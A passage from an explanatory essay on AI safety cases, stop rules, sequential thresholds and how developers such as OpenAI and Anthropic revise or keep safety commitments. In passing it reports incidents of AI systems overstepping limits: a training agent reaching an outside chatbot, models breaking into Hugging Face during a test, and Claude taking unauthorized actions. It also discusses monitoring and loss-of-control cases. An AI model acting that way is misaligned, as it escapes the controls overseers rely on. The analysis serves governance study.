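1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The results of the five looks are correlated, because each look includes all the data from the ones before. If every month adds the same amount of data, the correlation between the results at look j and a later look k is √(j/k). The correlation between the fourth and fifth looks is about 0.89, so the fifth adds only a little to the chance of error. But the total chance of error keeps rising with more looks. It is about 19 per cent with ten, and a firm that kept looking for ever would eventually find a difference that wasn't there.

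A sequential design corrects this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the overall chance of a false alarm is still 5 per cent. One version, by Stuart Pocock, uses the same threshold every time. Another, by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. For five looks, it requires the difference at look k, measured in standard errors, to exceed:

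2.04 × √(5/k)

The thresholds below are the probabilities that chance alone would produce so large a difference at that look.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Chance of a false alarm over all five | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's design gives the firm a reasonable chance of stopping early. O'Brien and Fleming's design suits a firm that expects to finish the experiment, because its last threshold is close to the ordinary 5 per cent. If the firm can't be sure when it will check the data, it can use a later method by Gordon Lan and David DeMets, which fixes in advance how much of the 5 per cent chance of a false positive the firm may use up as the data arrive.

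The firm can apply different standards to good and bad news. It might check for theft every day without correcting for repeated checks, because it would lose only a few days of payments to a false alarm. It should be much stricter about early signs of safety. If it plans to widen the release the first time the agent appears safe enough, each additional check gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass by luck.

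### Rules for changing the system

The evidence in a safety case applies to a particular version of a system, but developers update AI systems constantly. A firm might leave a known fault unfixed if every update required a new safety case, yet the evidence would soon be out of date without any requirement to renew it.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, deals with this through predetermined change control plans. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on using them for AI software in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each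 time. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

The invoice firm could write a small plan of its own:

| Change | Test before release | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the agent on new forgeries | It stops at least as many of 1,000 unseen fake bills as the version in the safety case | Keep the present version |
| A new approval screen | Owners notice at least as many planted errors | Restore the old screen |
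| Negotiating with suppliers | None, because the plan does not cover it | Not applicable; the firm must write a new safety case first |

The first test compares each update with the version in the safety case, which matters when updates are frequent. If the firm instead compared each version with the one before and tolerated a drop of one percentage point, twelve updates could each pass and together take the agent from stopping 97 per cent of fake bills to stopping 85 per cent. The test bills also have to be new, or the designers may build an agent that recognises only the ones it was tested on.

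This kind of plan covers only changes the developer can describe beforehand. That's probably enough for retraining an invoice agent. It is less suitable for replacing the underlying model with a far more capable one, because it may be impossible to list the new model's added abilities.

### What to leave open

Most of a release plan should stay open to change. The firm can cut its price from $50 to $30, add a weekly spending report, advertise to florists, or test demand in hardware shops before bakeries. If these decisions turn out badly, the firm bears most of the loss.

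Before making a change, the firm can ask whether it would make any condition in the safety case false. A lower price usually wouldn't, but a new group of customers might. For example, if an accountant runs the agent for a hundred clients, one stolen password could expose all of them, and the safety case for stage 3 doesn't cover that risk. The firm can sell to accountants, but only after checking whether the claim still holds for them.

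A safety case can also leave open how a requirement will be met. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a process in which regulators publish "acceptable means of compliance", which are recognised ways of showing that a car meets the rules, and manufacturers may propose others. Likewise, the invoice firm could promise to discover a large attack by the next day without promising to use the telephone. Before it stopped making the calls, it would need to show that the replacement method worked as well.

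### Thresholds set in ignorance

McGrath and colleagues object that stopping conditions reflect only what a firm knew when it wrote them. This objection is stronger under deep uncertainty. Before stage 3, nobody knows how often forgers will attack 500 businesses, so the firm's limit of two forged payments a month is a guess. If it is far too strict, the firm might abandon a good product.

The firm can accept that the number may be wrong and still fix the procedure for changing it:

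- It may tighten a threshold at any time.
- It may loosen one only at a gate, and only on evidence other than the result that crossed it.

Suppose the agent pays three forged bills in the second month. The rule halts unapproved payments, so owners go back to approving every bill. The team thinks the threshold of two was too strict. It can't use the three forgeries to prove this, since the rule was meant to catch them. But it could collect records showing that bookkeepers at similar businesses pay five forged bills in every 20,000. Someone outside the team could then decide at the gate whether those records justify a higher threshold for the next stage, and could ask the customers' banks for their view.

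The rules for tightening and loosening a threshold differ because needless tightening costs the firm some sales, while needless loosening costs its customers money. The pressure to loosen is also greatest just after a bad month. Tightening can do harm too, for example when the agent suddenly stops after customers have dismissed their bookkeepers. The firm should therefore prepare a safe fallback, such as a return to approval with a few days of help from its own staff.

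This procedure can't protect against a threshold that is too lax. The firm has little reason to look for one, and a month without a crossing will feel like success. A scheduled review at each gate would help, particularly if the reviewer has to ask what threshold the firm would choose if it didn't already have one.

Any procedure can also hold back an excellent agent, which might spend three months under a mistaken limit while its owners gather evidence. For an agent that handles invoices, that delay seems acceptable because the same procedure keeps the firm from rewriting its promises during a bad week. The delay would be harder to accept for a medical system that was saving lives, so its stop rule should also count the harm of stopping.

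### How far AI developers have got

Early guidance for AI developers concentrated on thresholds. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific precautions at each one, and being prepared to pause if these were not in place. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found twelve of them. The policies allow developers to revise them as they learn more.

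A safety case written once before launch can go out of date without anyone noticing. To address this, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. A developer would connect parts of the argument to measurements taken while the system was in use, so that a change in a measurement would show which part needed review. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work even earlier, before the final training run, when it is less of a burden.

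Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) compares a model's test results before deployment with performance levels set in advance. Reaching one of these levels suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, but the company's decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company then documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

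This contains much of what a safety case needs, but the acceptance criterion is only partly fixed, which leaves room for judgement. The company has sometimes used its judgement to be more cautious, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company could also use the same freedom to explain away a bad result.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI systems develop unexpected complexity as they become more capable, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

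*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes several commitments in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. After the training team has written its case, another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and independently estimates the risk, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers something that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw.

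The last rule can halt training because a condition in the safety case has turned out to be false, whereas most stop rules apply only after harm or a warning of harm. The dissenting report is similarly useful because it makes someone responsible for finding false conditions early. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks, so they were not yet as settled as the argument for commitments requires.

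In November OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to outsiders, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. When staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters more. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and re-examines the alerts from internal use.

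These reviews are hold points. The first comes before a model leaves isolation, well before customers see it, which suits a model that can do harm from inside the laboratory. Each review also addresses a different question, because the safeguards that justify one stage may be absent from the next.

A recent incident suggests how hard a stop rule can be to carry out. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that doesn't limit how long people take to decide whether to give the order. An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts wouldn't have helped either, because someone had started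 looking at this one almost immediately. The 30-minute rule from August comes closer to addressing the delay, since it sets a deadline for the decision.

OpenAI also decides whether its own safety cases are good enough. A committee of its foundation's board oversees the process, and the September guidelines would give auditors enough access to check a case. But unlike a self-driving car's safety case, OpenAI's don't need approval from an outside authority. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company wanted Congress to adopt mandatory national AI safety requirements based on what systems can do.

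Outside review of safety cases might not achieve much yet. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time auditing safety cases and more time producing evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can.

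Fixed commitments would make some of these claims more precise. An auditor can check whether a company paused within 30 minutes, or whether a model had internet access during training. But commitments can't supply a missing measurement, and developers can't honestly write an acceptance criterion for a model's intentions without a way to measure them. Until they have one, a safety case about loss of control has to rest mainly on operating limits and stop rules, and on evidence that the model cannot get around them. OpenAI's models got around such limits in July, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

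## When commitments are revised or broken

The invoice firm has promised to halt unapproved payments if the agent pays two forged bills in a month. The firm wrote that rule and can rewrite it, and its managers may have strong reasons to do so once the agent pays the second forged bill. They may have learned something new about forgery, or they may find that halting the payments hurts the business, as they knew it would when they adopted the rule.

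### A rule that looks worse when it is needed

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once there are houses, building dams costs less than letting the houses flood, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and move in. Economists call the government's plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan beforehand, but the government will not want to carry it out later, even though its aims stay the same and nothing surprises it.

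The firm's stop rule can fail in the same way. Suppose many owners have dismissed their bookkeepers, so a halt would cost them and the firm $200,000 in late fees, emergency help and lost sales. If the firm carries on while its designers look for a repair, forgers will take another $120,000. After the second forgery, carrying on would therefore cost $80,000 less than halting.

Before launch, the firm also has to consider how forgers will respond to the rule. If they are sure that the firm will halt after two forged payments of $1,500 each, a new trick will earn them only $3,000, and few will bother to develop one. If they expect the firm to carry on, a trick is worth far more. With invented probabilities, the costs look like this:

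| What forgers expect | Chance that they develop a trick | Cost if they do | Expected cost before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm will halt | 10% | $203,000 | $20,300 |
| The firm will carry on | 80% | $123,000 | $98,400 |

As estimated before launch, the rule saves the firm $78,100 on average, but it costs $80,000 in the month when the firm has to apply it. If forgers expect the managers not to apply the rule that month, it won't deter them.

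This conflict arises as customers come to depend on the agent. While owners still check their own bills, a halt might cost only $50,000, and the firm would choose to halt even without a rule. The regulator that sets an adaptive speed limit avoids the conflict because keeping the limit stays in its interest.

### Learning, drift and response to rivals

A firm that changes a commitment hasn't necessarily given in to temptation. Three different things can lie behind the change:

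| Kind of change | What has changed | Example from the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The evidence about the risk | One of the two "forgeries" turns out to be a real bill with a misprinted account number |
| Drift | Only the standard | The managers raise the limit from two forgeries to five because a halt would annoy customers |
| Response to rivals | What the firm gains or loses by keeping the commitment | A competitor launches an agent with no stop rule, and customers would leave during a halt |

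An outsider can try to tell these apart from the public record:

1. Compare the old and new texts, and note what the developer may now do that it could not do before.
2. Look for evidence about the risk that emerged between the two dates, and check that it supports a change in this direction. If it does, the change is learning.
3. Look for reasons that concern competitors, and check whether the competitors have already acted or the developer only expects them to. A change that rests on these reasons is a response to rivals.
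4. If neither kind of reason supports the change, treat it as drift.

Developers often give several reasons at once, so it helps to ask whether each would justify the change alone. A developer also deserves more suspicion if it loosens a standard just after a model has failed it than if it does so when no model is near the limit. The test can't detect a reason that the developer keeps to itself. It also shows only what kind of change took place, not whether the change was wise, since a response to rivals can be wise and a developer can learn the wrong lesson.

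### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The version of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. The company must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

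- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI wrote down this response to rivals in advance, so readers of the framework know roughly when it might lower its standard. The third condition gives little protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. If 500 would-be attackers used only OpenAI's service, the number who succeeded would rise from 25 to 195. An honest assessment under the first condition would rule this out, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

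OpenAI updated its risk framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". An outsider would need results from both the longer and shorter reviews to tell whether OpenAI had learned to find the same faults in less time or had let its standards slip and found fewer.

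### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched capability levels to required safeguards, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

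In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment, and it now separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to stay in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

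Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, the capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

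The first reason reflects learning about how well anyone can measure the risk. It supports replacing fixed levels with a broader argument about safety, but not dropping a pause, since a developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has at least as much reason to stop. Anthropic had treated doubtful cases cautiously and added the safeguards.

The other two reasons have more to do with rivals and governments. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic removed its pledge on the basis of a forecast, without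 waiting for the kind of confirmed rival release that OpenAI's clause requires.

Semafor also quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer onto the rocks. Competition was similarly foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic says it recognised then that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would have stepped in by the time it needed them. So by 2026 it had mainly learned that governments had not stepped in.

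The way Anthropic made the change had some merits. It acted before reaching the higher levels and explained its reasons publicly. It rejected the option of keeping the pledge but defining the higher levels so loosely that it would never have to pause, which would have weakened the pledge without admitting it. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But the company says its new safety goals are not "hard commitments", so it can miss them without breaking a promise.

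Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Frequent revision suits a subject that changes monthly, but it also makes slow drift harder to spot because each version may differ only slightly from the last. Outsiders are more likely to notice it if they compare the current version with the first one as well as the previous one.

The strongest public objection came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the statement, which gathered more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The February change did weaken Anthropic's pledges,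 because the company gave up a promise to stop, but it wasn't made quietly, since the company announced it and argued for it at length.

### OpenAI's pauses and a release it abandoned

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

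These steps count as learning. OpenAI named two new pieces of evidence, the break-in at Hugging Face and the early test results for Astra, and both supported more caution. The new precautions also required substantial computing power. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much as the monitored models did.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its earlier commitment. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and testing under tighter security while keeping many other tasks paused. This was allowed if OpenAI had already settled what the Critical standard was; otherwise, it had only slowed development when the framework required a halt. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected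 to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but in August it had not yet done so.

Some outsiders doubted the stated reason for the pause. *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes commenters who wondered whether laboratories would start to use safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. OpenAI's finances are consistent with either explanation. Investors were disappointed that revenue had grown only 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while operating losses had widened. A pause hurts a company in that position, but the company would also welcome a respectable excuse for a failed run.

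Anthropic's conduct that month shows how incomplete the public record can be. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September, it had disclosed that it paused some training after incidents involving its own models, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Anyone who applied the test in mid-August would therefore have recorded no pause at Anthropic. The company used the pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models trained. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

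OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after the agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and resumed on 1 October. The company was learning here too, and faster than in the summer, when it had let an evaluation continue despite warnings.

By contrast, OpenAI kept its standard and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra when the model failed to meet it. This is better evidence of a working commitment than a pause after an accident, since no public scandal forced the decision. But OpenAI had not published the standard in a form outsiders could check, so they have to take its word that the model fell short and that a weaker standard would not have been enough.

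### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to tighten the security of its model weights and improve alignment. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

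*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He had given his reasons two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that he had become convinced over the previous few months that AI companies must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. By the test, this is learning, more about the pace of progress than about any one model.

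However, Anthropic has promised little about what will follow the delay. It has set a hold point in January but published no criterion for passing it, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company has met its own standard or lost patience. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

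The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay covers one training run while the rest of the company's research continues, and that research can make the postponed run more productive. A waiting period recurs with every model, so its effects build up:

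| Waiting period, if the developer keeps it throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide distributions. Amodei wants lawmakers to impose the longer period, and the figures for it rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland welcomes both versions but wants a much longer slowdown.

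The delay could have benefits that the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect its weights and improve alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Six weeks of their effort could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But the estimate undercuts any claim that the delay gives governments or other companies time to prepare.

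### What can hold a commitment in place

Publishing a standard lets outsiders see when it changes. Anthropic also says its published policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. But publication didn't stop the company from dropping its pledge to pause, and critics had little power to punish it for doing so. The day after the November statement, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors.

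**Outside assessors** can examine records the public can't see, such as training records that would show whether a company paused for safety or because a run failed. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would work with METR on reviews of the summer's incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. Its policy also requires expert review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, by people without major conflicts of interest. Assessors can report that a company has broken a commitment, but they can't enforce it, and the company usually chooses them.

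Boards have the authority to stop a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. This arrangement can hold a product team to its promises, but it is weaker when the whole company wants to change course. Adner and Levinthal saw the same difficulty in expecting a firm to bind itself. The Anthropic board member who spoke of the mast, for example, was defending the decision to drop the pledge.

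**Law** is the only one of these that a developer can't revise by itself. By the end of 2026, three American states had passed laws on safety frameworks for the largest developers, and the EU had its code of practice. Most of these rules require developers to make commitments and follow them, but let developers choose what to commit to.

| Rule | Main duties | Does it fix the content? |
|---|---|---|
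| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish and justify any material change within 30 days; report serious incidents within 15 days | No. It lists the subjects to cover, and the developer sets the standards |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
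| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, but someone else checks the developer's conduct |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Assess four named types of risk; set acceptance criteria; go ahead only if the risks meet them | Partly. It fixes the risks and the procedure, and the developer sets the criteria |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the deadlines and fines in New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits. The EU Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

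A law that requires developers to state and follow their own rules helps against drift. California's law lets a company lower its standard, but the company has to publish the new text and a justification, the two things an outsider needs for the test above. Illinois's auditors should be able to catch a company that keeps its published rules but quietly stops following them.

These laws also give companies a reason to promise less, since a modest framework is harder to break than an ambitious one. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators may therefore have the least power to enforce the most demanding promises.

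The fines are also small. In New York, a first violation can cost up to $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Lawsuits could cost far more. Amodei argues that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

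Amodei's proposed law would go further than any of the four by letting the government block a release, or an internal training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over every use of it, because the science of measuring these risks is so poor. A compulsory waiting period of a fixed number of days would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to agree on how dangerous a particular model is. People could still argue over which models are powerful enough to count.

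Even without a law, the invoice firm could sign a contract that lets its customers' bank block unapproved payments after the second forgery in a month, without asking the firm. The bank would lose little from a halt, so the $80,000 that tempts the managers wouldn't tempt the bank. The firm would keep the right to show the bank new evidence and ask for a higher limit.
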